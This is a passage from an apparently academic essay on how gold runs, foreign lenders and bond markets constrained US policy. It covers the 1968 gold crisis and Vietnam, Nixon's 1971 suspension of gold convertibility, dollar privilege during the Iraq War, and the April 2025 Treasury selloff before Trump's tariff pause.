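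The United States still needed the cooperation of other governments, and made concessions to get it. At a conference in Stockholm at the end of March, ministers advanced a plan for Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the IMF would create to supplement gold and dollars. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* explains that Washington had accepted a European veto over future increases in IMF quotas. France's partners had sided with the United States, but they expected Johnson to get his tax bill through Congress. Rostow wrote that the bill had become as much a world issue as the price of gold.

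Johnson asked for a temporary tax surcharge in 1967, but Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House tax-writing committee, would not allow it without spending cuts. Johnson refused to cut his social programmes until after the gold crisis, when he gave in. Congress passed the surcharge and the cuts in June 1968, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to support the dollar and curb inflation. Johnson's concession to Mills is the best evidence that the run on gold changed American policy. He had held out for a year, and Rostow's memos show that foreign central bankers were pressing for the tax increase as American gold reserves fell.

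### Whether gold limited the war

The effect on the war is more disputed. In a 1996 article, the historian Robert Collins called the events of 1968 the most serious economic crisis since the Great Depression. He argued that they helped persuade Johnson to cap the escalation in Vietnam, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Forgotten Economic Crisis of '68*. His claim is limited to how many more troops Johnson sent, and it allows for other causes.

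The Treasury had a chance to influence the decision. Johnson asked Clark Clifford, his incoming defence secretary, to review the military's request, and Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler joined Clifford's task force. Fowler said in an interview for WGBH's *Economic consequences of meeting the troop requests in 1968* (1981) that he was sure he had warned Clifford that more troops would enlarge an already alarming deficit. Another passage, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Henry H. Fowler* (1981), puts the extra cost at about $10 billion in the next fiscal year. That would have raised spending on the war by about a third, just as Mills was demanding cuts. Fowler was speaking 13 years later, but his account fits what Congress and the foreign central banks wanted at the time.

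Fowler also took part in the discussions before Johnson's speech. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* lists him at a lunch on 22 March with Johnson, Clifford and the other main advisers on Vietnam, which lasted more than three hours. In the speech, Johnson warned of a threat to the dollar and urged Congress to pass the tax bill. He and his advisers probably saw the war and the gold crisis as connected.

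The timing, however, counts against the view that gold decided the matter. Clifford's group presented its recommendation on 4 and 5 March, ten days before the record gold loss. It proposed only 22,000 additional troops (Vivian, 2019), turning down most of the request. Still, the advisers could already have feared a crisis, because investors had been buying gold heavily since November.

They also had strong reasons that had nothing to do with gold. More than 500,000 Americans were already in Vietnam, and Tet had shown that the enemy could still attack almost anywhere. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *The New York Times Reports that General William C. Westmoreland has Requested* says that Clifford was inclined to refuse the reinforcements after questioning senior defence officials. Sending the full number would have required Johnson to call up reservists in an election year. On 10 March the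 New York Times revealed the request and the divisions over it. Two days later Eugene McCarthy, a senator running against the war, came close to beating Johnson in the New Hampshire primary.

The surviving records do not show how much weight Johnson gave to each of these. He met his foreign policy advisers for nearly two hours on 8 March, between Clifford's report and the newspaper story, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, no notes of the meeting have been found. Fowler is not on the list of those present.

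The period after the run is a better test of whether gold was the main limit on the war. If it was, Johnson or Nixon should have felt freer to escalate once the dollar recovered, which it did quickly. Deming's provisional figure for 1968 was a payments surplus of $1.75 billion, measured by transactions with foreign governments and central banks. Yet neither president revived the request for 206,000 troops, and Nixon began bringing soldiers home in 1969. He was still willing to spend on the war in other ways. By Sargent's figures, American aid to South Vietnam doubled from $1.9 billion in 1968 to $3.9 billion in 1973.

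The United States could have afforded more defence spending, which reached almost 14% of GDP during the Korean War and never exceeded 9.1% during Vietnam. But President Truman had raised taxes for Korea, and by 1968 Congress would not raise them for Vietnam without spending cuts elsewhere. Gold losses made it riskier to borrow the money instead. They probably strengthened the case against the largest reinforcements, but the Tet Offensive, doubts within the administration and domestic opposition are enough to explain why Johnson stopped escalating. The evidence that gold losses forced the change is much weaker than the evidence that the run on the pound forced Britain out of Egypt.

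### Nixon closes the gold window

The measures of 1968 protected the reserves for about three years, helped by high American interest rates that drew dollars back from abroad. When the Federal Reserve eased policy in 1971, investors moved money into currencies they expected to rise, especially the German mark. To stop their currencies rising, foreign central banks had to buy the dollars investors were selling. West Germany stopped defending its exchange rate in May. By summer the American gold stock was down to roughly $10 billion, and foreign governments and central banks held about three times as much in dollars.

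On 15 August 1971 Nixon announced that the United States would no longer convert foreign governments' dollars into gold, a decision known as closing the gold window. He also imposed a 10% surcharge on imports and froze wages and prices for 90 days. He presented the suspension of gold convertibility as temporary, but no later government reversed it.

Johnson's advisers had considered the same step. In a memo of 14 March 1968, Rostow wrote that without an agreement on the gold pool, the United States would have to suspend convertibility for governments too, at least for a time. He predicted chaos in the financial markets, but suggested that suspension might be the only way to push other countries into a sensible long-term arrangement. Those countries agreed to enough that year to make suspension unnecessary. Washington's threat was credible because a collapse of the system would have hurt them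 as well.

Sargent writes that Nixon's immediate aim was a cheaper dollar. He could not achieve this alone, because other governments set their exchange rates against the dollar. If the United States raised the official gold price by 10%, other governments could do the same in their own currencies and leave exchange rates unchanged. The import surcharge gave those governments a reason to negotiate, because it would hurt their exporters until they agreed to new rates.

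Foreign governments had poor options. They could keep buying dollars to hold their exchange rates, but this meant creating more of their own money, which risked inflation, and they could no longer exchange the dollars for gold. If they stopped buying, their currencies would rise and their exports would become more expensive. They could use capital controls to keep unwanted money out, or retaliate against the US import surcharge and risk a trade war with a country that protected many of them militarily. Japan bought dollars for about two weeks before it let the yen float.

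In December the main industrial countries reached a settlement at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The United States raised the official price of gold to $38 an ounce and dropped the surcharge, and other countries accepted higher values for their currencies. The yen went from 360 to the dollar to 308. For a Japanese holder, $1 billion fell in value from 360 billion yen to 308 billion, a loss of over 14%. Governments that had kept their dollars, often at Washington's request, paid for part of the American adjustment. The new rates did not last, and by March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

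A weaker state could not have done this with so little damage to itself. If Britain had let the pound fall in 1956, holders of sterling could have moved into dollars. Holders of dollars in 1971 had no comparable alternative. The markets for marks and yen were much smaller, and the German and Japanese governments did not want large inflows of foreign money. Other countries kept using the dollar even after the United States broke its promise about gold, an advantage that mattered more in later decades. Grant and Keohane's claim that powerful states do not depend on markets is therefore partly right about this case, because investors and foreign central banks could make the promise hard to keep but could not stop Washington from abandoning it.

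### The pressure that remained

Investors could still sell the dollar. Their sales could no longer drain American gold reserves, because the government had stopped promising to sell gold at a fixed price, but a falling dollar made imports more expensive. American consumer prices rose by about 11% in 1974. The end of the gold promise was only one cause, and probably not the largest. Oil producers had sharply raised their prices, the Federal Reserve had kept monetary policy loose before the 1972 election, and Nixon's price controls had delayed some increases until he lifted them. Interest rates rose as lenders came to expect more inflation.

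This pressure eventually changed policy as well. In November 1978, after months of heavy selling, President Jimmy Carter's administration announced a programme to support the dollar. The Federal Reserve raised its discount rate, the rate it charged banks for loans, by one percentage point to 9.5%. The Treasury also arranged to borrow German marks and Swiss francs so it could buy dollars. Although the government had no gold price to defend, it still accepted higher interest rates at home and took on debt in currencies it could not print.

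## Dollar privilege and the Iraq War, 2003–2008

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over the objections of France, Germany, Russia and China. Two months later President George W. Bush signed a large tax cut, although the budget was already in deficit. The government sold bonds to cover the gap, and foreigners bought most of the extra debt. Carter had to borrow marks and francs to support the dollar in 1978, but Bush's Treasury borrowed only dollars, and in most years it paid between 4% and 5% on ten-year loans.

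Dollar privilege is the ability of the United States to borrow more, and more cheaply, because the world wants to hold dollars. The French finance minister Valéry Giscard d'Estaing called it exorbitant in 1965, while his government was exchanging its own dollars for gold. The privilege survived the end of gold convertibility. It weakens market discipline in several overlapping ways, so estimates of the separate effects cannot simply be added together.

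### Where the privilege comes from

The American government owes dollars, which it can create, so foreign lenders bear the loss when the dollar falls. The country as a whole can even gain. Gourinchas and Rey (2022), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, explain that most American assets abroad are in foreign currencies, while Americans owe foreigners mainly dollars. If those foreign-currency assets are worth 60% of GDP, a 10% rise in foreign currencies increases their dollar value by 6% of GDP and leaves the dollar debts unchanged. If a country has borrowed in foreign currency, its debts grow when its own currency falls.

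Foreign central banks and other government bodies also keep much of their dollar savings in Treasury bonds, the US government's debt. They respond less to yields than private investors do, because central banks often buy dollars for other reasons, such as holding down their own currencies. Between January 2003 and March 2004, Japan sold about 35 trillion yen, worth over $300 billion, to slow the yen's rise. China held its currency at about 8.28 to the dollar until July 2005 by buying the dollars its exporters earned. Both policies left the governments with dollars to invest.

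Francis and Veronica Warnock (2009), in *International Capital Flows and U.S. Interest Rates*, used monthly data from 1984 to 2005 to estimate how much foreign purchases of US government bonds lowered the ten-year Treasury yield. After accounting for expected inflation and growth, short-term interest rates and the budget deficit, they estimated that the yield in 2005 would have been about 0.8 percentage points higher without those purchases. But Glenn Rudebusch, Eric Swanson and Tao Wu (2006) studied the low yields of the same period with a different model and found that foreign official purchases had played little or no role.

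Investors of all kinds accept a lower return on Treasuries because the bonds are very safe and easy to sell. The interest they give up is called the convenience yield. In *The Aggregate Demand for Treasury Debt*, Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen (2012) measured it by comparing Treasury yields with those on moderately risky corporate bonds from 1926 to 2008. Part of that gap is compensation for the risk that a company will default. To separate this from the convenience yield, they looked at how the gap changed with the supply of Treasuries.

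When the government had little debt relative to GDP, Treasuries were scarce and investors gave up more interest to own them. As debt grew, the gap narrowed, until at some point further debt made no difference. Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen treated the gap that remained at that point as the price of default risk and anything above it as convenience. After allowing for changes in market risk, they arrived at this relationship:

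convenience yield = 4.95 × (0.546 − D)

D is the ratio of publicly held debt to GDP, and the result is in percentage points. The convenience yield is zero once debt exceeds 54.6% of GDP. It averaged 0.73 percentage points over the whole period, which saved the government interest worth about 0.25% of GDP a year.

In 2007 American GDP was about $13.75 trillion, so a saving of 0.25% of GDP was worth about $34 billion. The true figure was probably higher, because debt was only about 35% of GDP. At that ratio the formula gives a convenience yield of almost one percentage point and a saving of about $47 billion. In *U.S. Debt to China* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Drezner cites a similar estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, which put the net economic benefit of issuing the reserve currency at $40 billion to $70 billion a year.

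Finally, Americans earn more on what they own abroad than foreigners earn in the United States. Gourinchas and Rey put the difference at about 2.5% a year from 1952 to 2015, counting both income and changes in market value. They reconstructed the country's foreign assets and debts quarter by quarter, starting from Treasury surveys made during the Second World War. Their estimate depends on how they explain a slight mismatch between official records of purchases and of holdings. It is 3.1% if the mismatch consists entirely of unrecorded capital gains and losses, and 1.9% if it consists of misrecorded purchases and sales. It falls to about 1% if they assume that direct investment, such as owning a foreign subsidiary, earns Americans the same return abroad as it earns foreigners in the United States.

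If American assets abroad and foreign assets in America are each worth as much as GDP, an excess return of 2.5% on the American assets brings in 2.5% of GDP a year, enough to pay for a trade deficit of that size without new foreign debt. Americans earn more largely because they hold mostly shares and companies abroad, which return more over time than debt, while foreigners hold a great deal of American debt. Most of the gain goes to American firms and savers. The Treasury benefits directly only from the lower yield on its bonds.

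### Paying for the war

The Congressional Research Service calculated that the US Congress approved about $590 billion for the Iraq War between 2003 and 2008. The table compares this with the federal deficit, the ten-year Treasury yield and foreign holdings of Treasuries, official and private. The war funding and deficits are for fiscal years, which end in September, and the other figures are for calendar years.

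| Year | Approved for Iraq ($ billion) | Federal deficit ($ billion) | Average ten-year yield (%) | Treasuries held abroad at year-end ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 53 | 378 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 2004 | 76 | 413 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 2005 | 86 | 318 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 102 | 248 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 2007 | 131 | 161 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 2008 | 142 | 459 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

War funding equaled about 30% of the deficits over these years, which totaled nearly $2 trillion. The funding figure leaves out interest and the future care of veterans, which Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes included in *The Three Trillion Dollar War* (2008). The annual cost was still modest for such a large economy. The Congressional Research Service puts it at about 1% of GDP in the war's most expensive year, 2008, against 2.3% for Vietnam in 1968. Sargent's higher estimate for Vietnam makes the contrast greater. The government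 could have paid for the war with taxes, and the deficit was shrinking until the financial crisis. Lenders had less reason to worry than in Johnson's time, so the war was a fairly mild test of their patience.

Foreign governments and central banks held roughly $800 billion of Treasuries at the end of 2002 and more than $2 trillion at the end of 2008. China's reported holdings rose from about $120 billion to about $730 billion, and China overtook Japan as the largest foreign holder in September 2008.

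Between June 2004 and June 2006 the Federal Reserve raised its short-term interest rate from 1% to 5.25%, yet the ten-year Treasury yield rose only from about 4.7% to 5.1%. Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, called this a "conundrum". Buying by foreign governments and central banks may explain part of it, if the Warnocks are right. Investors also expected low inflation, and yields were low in other rich countries too.

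The dollar fell against the euro, which cost about $1.08 in March 2003 and nearly $1.60 in July 2008. A European who held dollars throughout lost almost a third of their value in euros. A government with foreign-currency debt or a fixed exchange rate would have faced a crisis, but the United States had neither. American consumer prices rose by about 3% a year, and the US government did not try to defend the dollar.

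The government had $5.8 trillion of publicly held debt in September 2008. The Warnocks' estimate implies that without cheap foreign money, yields on this debt would have been 0.8 percentage points higher, which would eventually have added roughly $46 billion a year in interest. This is about a third of the war funding for 2008, or 0.3% of GDP. The extra interest might have made the tax cuts harder to defend, but it would probably not have ended a war that the president was determined to fight.

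### Why foreign lenders did not object

There is no public record of any government selling Treasuries, or threatening to, because of Iraq. France and Germany were the war's most prominent opponents among America's allies, but they held far fewer Treasuries than Japan, which supported the invasion and later sent non-combat troops. China opposed the war and was buying Treasuries quickly, but it bought them to hold down its currency, and stopping would have hurt its exporters.

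Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from the constraints that states place on one another when they bargain for economic advantage. By this standard, the foreign central banks that lent to the United States were not holding it accountable, since their reasons for lending had nothing to do with how it used its power. Grant and Keohane were right that Washington faced no financial sanction over Iraq, but it did depend on foreign lenders, who bought most of its new debt.

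Drezner's *Bad Debts* examines whether China could turn its loans into political power. It does not study the Iraq War, but its argument helps explain why the largest lender among the war's opponents did nothing. A state with large savings abroad can more easily resist demands from others because it does not need their money, but making a great power change its policy is much harder. Using terms from military strategy, Drezner argues that financial power helps China with deterrence but has little effect on compellence, which means forcing another state to act.

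Drezner judges that by 2010 China had not appreciably changed American policy on Taiwan, Iran, naval surveillance or the budget. At most, Washington had toned down its criticism of human rights in China and delayed a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. China did better with small countries. In 2007 it bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and gave $150 million in aid, and Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Drezner also thinks China got good terms in its oil deals with Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Brazil because those countries had more trouble finding foreign capital than the United States did.

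A large holder of Treasuries that sells them pushes down their price and probably the dollar, so it receives less for each further bond it sells and takes a loss on those it still owns. China reported $2.4 trillion of reserves at the end of 2009, and Drezner estimated that about two-thirds of its holdings were in dollars. He calculated that a 10% rise in China's currency would cause a paper loss equal to 3% of its GDP. A stronger currency would also make Chinese exports more expensive, and the United States was China's second-largest export market. Chinese households could not have made up for the lost sales, since they consumed less than 40% of GDP.

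China would also have had to put the money somewhere else. The euro area had no single government bond market, and the markets in yen, pounds and Swiss francs were too small. The IMF had created less than $400 billion of Special Drawing Rights. Drezner joked in a 2009 lecture, described in the Strauss Center's *Bad Debts* (2009), that a debt of a couple of billion dollars to China was the borrower's problem, while a debt of $2.3 trillion was China's.

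Chinese commentators did threaten financial retaliation. Major General Luo Yuan suggested punishing the United States by "dumping some U.S. government bonds" after it announced an arms sale to Taiwan. Drezner noted that such threats always seemed to come from officials with no influence over China's foreign economic policy.

Drezner assumes that the creditor wants to protect its money. A loss of 3% of GDP is severe in peacetime but might look acceptable to a government already facing a war over Taiwan. China had also never tried a large sale of US bonds for political ends, so his list of failures partly reflects a lack of attempts. If it did, the Federal Reserve could buy the bonds with newly created dollars. That would limit the rise in yields, although it could weaken the dollar further and add to inflation.

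Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, wrote in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that Russian officials approached China in the summer of 2008 with a plan to force Washington to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies with implicit government backing. Russia and China would both sell bonds the companies had issued. Paulson wrote that China refused, and Russia later denied the story. China held around $500 billion of such bonds and stood to lose heavily from a panic. The US government took control of both companies in September, which protected foreign bondholders. It had ample reason to do so even without foreign pressure, because the companies owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages.

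### Why investors bought Treasuries in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 began with American mortgages and became a worldwide panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. A crisis normally drives money out of the country where it starts, but investors bought US government bonds, and the ten-year yield fell from an average of 3.7% in September to 2.4% in December.

Part of the fall would have happened in any country, because a deep recession lowers inflation and leads the central bank to cut interest rates. To isolate the special demand for American bonds, Du, Im and Schreger compared Treasury yields with those on other rich governments' bonds, after converting the foreign payments into dollars at exchange rates fixed in advance. The gap, called the Treasury premium, averaged 0.21 percentage points on five-year bonds before the crisis and peaked at 0.9 points during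 it. On three-month debt it peaked at 2.8 points. Investors were giving up far more interest than usual to hold a Treasury instead of a similarly safe foreign bond.

Investors did this because they were certain the US government would repay in dollars, while they doubted almost every bank. Treasuries were also easy to sell, and lenders accepted them as collateral. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American mortgage securities, and when their lenders withdrew, they had to find dollars quickly. The Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion so that they could supply these banks.

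The crisis made even people who had lost no money more fearful. Gourinchas and Rey cite a study of an Italian bank's customers, whose average risk aversion doubled afterwards. It rose by a similar amount among customers without financial losses.

The same panic was expensive for Americans who owned foreign assets. In the updated slides for *Exorbitant Privilège and Exorbitant Duty*, Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli (2025) calculate that changes in market value cost the United States $1.9 trillion, or about 14% of GDP, between the end of 2007 and early 2009. The foreign shares and companies that Americans owned lost much of their value, while the Treasuries that foreigners owned kept their value and the dollar rose by about 8%.

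Gourinchas and Rey call this the "exorbitant duty" and compare it to insurance. Foreigners pay a premium in good years by accepting low returns on safe American debt, and they receive a payout in a crisis. In the simplest model, there are two countries of equal size. If one is two and a half times as averse to risk as the other, the less averse country ends up owning about 71% of the world's shares, partly with money borrowed from the more averse one. It earns more on average but loses more in a crash.

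The average excess return of 2.5% includes the losses of 2008, so the arrangement was still profitable over the long run. But those losses fell mainly on American companies, households and pension funds, while the government could borrow more cheaply. The crisis eased market pressure on the Treasury just as the federal deficit was about to exceed $1 trillion.

### How small the privilege might be

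The convenience yield that Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen measured comes only partly from the dollar's international role, since American banks and pension funds also value safe bonds. Other rich governments benefit from similar demand at home. Du and colleagues put the US government's borrowing advantage over them at only 0.21 percentage points before the crisis, or about $10 billion a year on the $5 trillion of debt outstanding in 2007. Their estimate probably understates the advantage, because converting foreign bonds into dollars removes any premium investors pay for the dollar itself. After the crisis, the measured advantage on five-year bonds averaged slightly less than zero.

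The excess return on foreign assets may not be unique to the United States. Nievas and Sodano (2024) studied 216 economies from 1970 to 2022 in *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege?* They found that since 2000 the gap between the yields on foreign assets and on foreign debts has grown significantly for the richest fifth of countries, weighted by population. If they are right, part of the American excess return comes from being a rich country rather than from issuing the reserve currency. Gourinchas and colleagues now put the American excess return at between 1.5% and 2.7% a year up to 2015, and they ask whether it is in long-term decline.

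Some Americans see the privilege as a burden. Stephen Miran, an economic adviser to President Donald Trump who is quoted in the slides, argued that foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency too expensive and hurts American exporters. He reasoned that if this demand makes borrowing only modestly cheaper, the damage to exports is large relative to the savings. But he saw one large benefit in the dollar's role, which lets Washington put financial pressure on other states at little expense.

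The arrangement also depends on trust. Gourinchas and Rey warn of a modern version of the Triffin dilemma. The United States no longer promises to exchange dollars for gold, but foreigners might still sell their dollar assets if they feared the dollar would plunge. In Gourinchas and Rey's model, this danger grows as the American economy shrinks relative to the rest of the world. Foreigners then want more insurance than the United States can easily provide, its losses in a crisis grow relative to its economy, and investors may start to doubt that it can bear them.

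### The dollar's position in 2026

Central banks are diversifying slowly. The dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from more than 85% in the 1970s to 56.70% at the end of June 2026, according to IMF figures reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?*. The share had been 57.18% three months earlier, but central banks' dollar holdings stayed almost unchanged at about $7.5 trillion. The dollar's share fell because they added nearly $100 billion in euros, as Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) also explains.

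Arab 48's *بنوك مركزية تتجه لتقليص الاعتماد على الدولار وزيادة حيازات اليورو واليوان* (2026) reports a survey of 90 institutions with over $10 trillion of assets. Their average forecast was for central banks to hold 52% of their reserves in dollars in ten years' time, 23% in euros and 5% in Chinese yuan, which would leave the dollar well ahead. The pound, the previous main reserve currency, also declined gradually. Its share of known reserves fell from about 64% in 1899 to 48% in 1913, and the dollar overtook it only in the mid-1920s, according to Al Bayan's *هيمنة الدولار لم تنته بعد*.

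The IMF's figures exclude gold, which has overtaken Treasuries in central banks' reserves, according to Varghese's *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide*. They also exclude dollars that governments hold indirectly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that official dollar reserves have barely changed in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have accumulated foreign assets. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank.

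The convenience yield has weakened more than the reserve share suggests. Publicly held American debt is now about 100% of GDP, far above the level at which Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen's formula puts the yield at zero. The formula is a rough guide at best, since it relies heavily on data from the 1940s and 1950s, when the Federal Reserve was supporting bond prices. But more recent evidence supports its result for long-term debt. According to Al Bayan, a late 2025 study by Wenxin Du, Ritt Keerati and Jesse Schreger found that the premium on long-term Treasuries had at times turned negative, meaning investors wanted extra interest to hold them. The premium on dollar cash and short-term Treasury debt held up better.

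Between May 2025 and April 2026, foreign official investors bought a net $121 billion of American shares and sold a net $18 billion of long-term Treasuries, according to Al Bayan. That period includes some of the recent turmoil in the Treasury market. The sales are tiny compared with these investors' total holdings, but a central bank that swaps Treasuries for American shares keeps that money in dollars without lending it to the US government.

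## The Treasury market and American policy, 2025–2026

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced the steepest rise in American tariffs since the 1930s. On 9 April, about 13 hours after the highest rates took effect, he suspended much of the increase while investors were selling US government bonds. No other government could grant or refuse the United States a rescue loan, as Washington could with Britain during the Suez crisis, and the United States had no fixed exchange rate to defend. If the selling changed Trump's mind, investors restrained a powerful state by themselves, despite dollar privilege.

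### From the announcement to the pause

Trump's plan put a 10% tariff on almost all imports from 5 April and higher rates on about 60 trading partners from 9 April. He announced it on 2 April after American markets had closed, so the table's figures for that day predate the news. The dollar index measures the dollar against six other currencies, and the S&P 500 tracks the shares of large American companies.

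| Date in 2025 | Ten-year yield (%) | Dollar index | S&P 500 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 4.20 | 103.8 | 5,671 | Trump announces the tariffs in the evening |
| 3 April | 4.06 | 102.1 | 5,397 | Investors sell shares and buy Treasuries |
| 4 April | 4.01 | 103.0 | 5,074 | China announces retaliation |
| 7 April | 4.15 | 103.3 | 5,062 | Trump threatens China with a further 50% |
| 8 April | 4.26 | 102.9 | 4,983 | A Treasury auction attracts weak demand |
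| 9 April | 4.34 | 102.9 | 5,457 | The higher tariffs begin, and Trump pauses most of them |
| 11 April | 4.48 | 100.1 | 5,363 | The pause is two days old |

At first investors sold shares and bought Treasuries, as they had in 2008, and on the morning of 4 April the ten-year yield dropped to about 3.9%. Shares lost more than 10% in two days, but Trump insisted that his policies would never change.

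On Monday 7 April investors began selling long-term Treasuries too. Shares jumped that morning on a false report that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause, then fell back when the White House denied it. By the end of Tuesday the 30-year yield was 4.72%, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update*. Blockworks' *Trade war hits Treasurys* reported that the ten-year yield climbed above 4.51% around midnight, as the tariff on Chinese goods rose to 104%. Axios' *The "Trump put" wasn't dead, it was just resting* (2025) reported a rise of half a percentage point in two days. The 30-year yield rose 0.46 percentage points over the week, which State Street, an asset manager, called the largest weekly increase in nearly four decades.

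On Wednesday the Treasury auctioned ten-year notes at 1 p.m. and found plenty of buyers. About 20 minutes later Trump announced on social media a 90-day tariff pause. Goods from countries that had not retaliated would face only the 10% rate in the meantime, while Chinese goods would face 125%. The S&P 500 closed up 9.5%.

### Why falling bonds and a falling dollar are unusual

In most countries a loss of confidence pushes down bond prices and the currency together. In the United States a scare normally has the opposite effect, as in 2008, when Treasury yields fell and the dollar rose. Yields rise when growth or inflation leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, but the higher return attracts foreign money and supports the dollar. If yields rise while the dollar falls, investors want fewer dollar assets even though those assets pay more.

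Between 2 and 11 April the ten-year yield rose by 0.28 points and the dollar lost 3.6%. But most of the dollar's fall came either on 3 April, when Treasuries were still gaining, or in the two days after the pause. From 4 to 9 April the yield rose by a third of a point while the dollar barely moved. Trump therefore decided on the pause before Treasuries and the dollar had clearly begun to fall together. By then, officials had seen Treasuries lose value during the worst slump in American shares for five years, when Treasuries would normally have gained.

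### Who was selling

Some of the selling came from hedge funds, investment firms that often trade with borrowed money. Perli (2025), the official in charge of the Federal Reserve's securities portfolio, examined the episode a month later in *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions*. He attributed part of the rise in yields to the collapse of a popular bet on swap spreads.

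An interest-rate swap is a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. The swap spread is the swap's fixed rate minus the yield on a Treasury of the same maturity. Many funds had borrowed to buy long-term Treasuries and agreed to pay the fixed rate on swaps. They expected the government to loosen banking rules, which would lead banks to buy more Treasuries and push Treasury yields down relative to swap rates.

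After the tariff announcement, the spread moved the other way. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of ten-year Treasuries and has put in $5 million of its own money. If the spread moves against it by 0.1 percentage points, it loses roughly $800,000, or 16% of its capital. Its lenders may then ask for more collateral, and if it has no cash it must sell Treasuries, which raises their yields and causes losses at other funds. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that by December 2024 hedge funds had borrowed $2.5 trillion in the repo market, where traders borrow cash against securities.

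Many traders suspected a larger problem in the basis trade. In this trade, funds buy Treasuries with borrowed money and sell futures, which are contracts to deliver Treasuries later at a slightly higher price. Perli put these positions at up to $1 trillion and found no evidence that funds had abandoned them. The gap between bond and futures prices was stable in April 2025, but it had jumped by about a percentage point in March 2020. Funds could still borrow at steady rates in the repo market, so they did not have to sell.

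Trading did become harder, as the difference between buying and selling prices roughly doubled for some long-term Treasuries and the number of orders waiting in the market for ten-year notes fell to about a quarter of its recent level. Perli judged this to be in line with interest-rate volatility and far less severe than in March 2020. He was partly judging the Federal Reserve's own safeguards, but the stable repo rates support his view. The Federal Reserve made no emergency bond purchases in April.

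The case for foreign selling is weaker. Jonathan Cohn, a strategist at the bank Nomura, told Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss that Treasuries' losses relative to swaps pointed to heavy selling by foreign investors such as pension funds. But unwinding the swap-spread trade produces the same pattern, and Cohn thought that had contributed too. Official data later showed that foreigners sold a net $40 billion or so of Treasuries in April 2025, less than half of one percent of the roughly $9 trillion they held. Monthly totals could hide heavier sales in the second week, and they cannot show why anyone sold. Foreigners could also have pushed the dollar down without selling bonds, by using currency contracts to protect themselves against a further fall. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, later attributed much of the dollar's decline to such hedging.

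The size of hedge funds' sales is also uncertain. MNI's *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April* (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve's stability report gave little detail because it lacked data. Still, the evidence shows that investors could alarm Washington without a foreign boycott, or even much foreign selling.

### Why Trump changed course

Trump gave several explanations that afternoon, which Bennett (2025) recorded for the White House press corps in *Pool Reports of April 9, 2025*. Trump said people had been getting "a little bit yippy, a little bit afraid". He said he had been watching the bond market, which was "very tricky", and had seen people getting "a little queasy" the night before. But he also said the decision was about more than bonds and he was rewarding countries that had not retaliated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more than 75 countries wanted to negotiate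 and that this had been Trump's "strategy all along".

Other evidence makes a long-planned pause unlikely. The day before the announcement, the White House press secretary told reporters that Trump was not considering a delay and expected the tariffs to take effect, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *How Scott Bessent Outfoxed Peter Navarro*. Trump's trade representative was defending the tariffs to Congress when the pause was announced and seemed not to expect it. Trump said the decision "probably came together early this morning" and that he had written the post without lawyers. He and Bessent may have planned to negotiate eventually, which would help explain why the pause treated cooperative countries better than China, but not why it came that day.

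The most detailed account is CNN's *How fears of a bond market catastrophe convinced Trump to hit pause* (Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues, 2025). Three people familiar with the decision told CNN that the Treasury Department's alarm about bonds was a central factor. White House economic officials briefed Trump on the bond sales that morning, and Bessent then raised his concerns with him directly. A few hours earlier, Bessent had publicly called the sales "uncomfortable, but normal."

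Share prices mattered as well. On 8 April the S&P 500 was 19% below its February peak, PolitiFact noted, and many Americans have their retirement savings in shares. According to Liptak and colleagues, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, persuaded Trump that the losses were using up political support he would need later. But the worst losses came on 3 and 4 April, and Trump held firm. Over the next two trading days shares fell by less than 2% in total, while bond yields rose quickly. The timing fits the bond market better than the stock market, although the earlier fall in shares may have left Trump less able to withstand another shock.

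Business leaders had also been calling the White House for days without visible effect. On Wednesday morning Trump watched Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, say on television that a recession was likely. By then the callers were citing the bond market, so much of their lobbying conveyed market pressure to the president.

Stein (2025), a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, wrote that there could be "little doubt" that worries about bonds drove the pause. When Time later asked Trump whether the bond market had caused it, he replied, "No, it wasn't for that reason", according to Fox Business' *Trump 'wasn't worried' about the bond market tsunami*. His first account deserves more weight because he gave it within hours and it embarrassed him somewhat. Investors probably determined the timing of the pause, and without them it might not have happened. This is hard to reconcile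 with Grant and Keohane's claim that powerful states do not depend on markets.

The retreat was only partial. The 10% tariff remained, as did separate tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars. By 10 April the total rate on Chinese goods was 145%. Fortune (2025) calculated that the new blanket tariff was less than half the average Trump had planned but four times the rate before his trade campaign. Investors kept selling bonds, and two days after the pause the ten-year yield was higher than on the 9th. That night the government retreated again, exempting smartphones, computers, chips and some other electronics from the 10% tariff and from the 125% rate on China.

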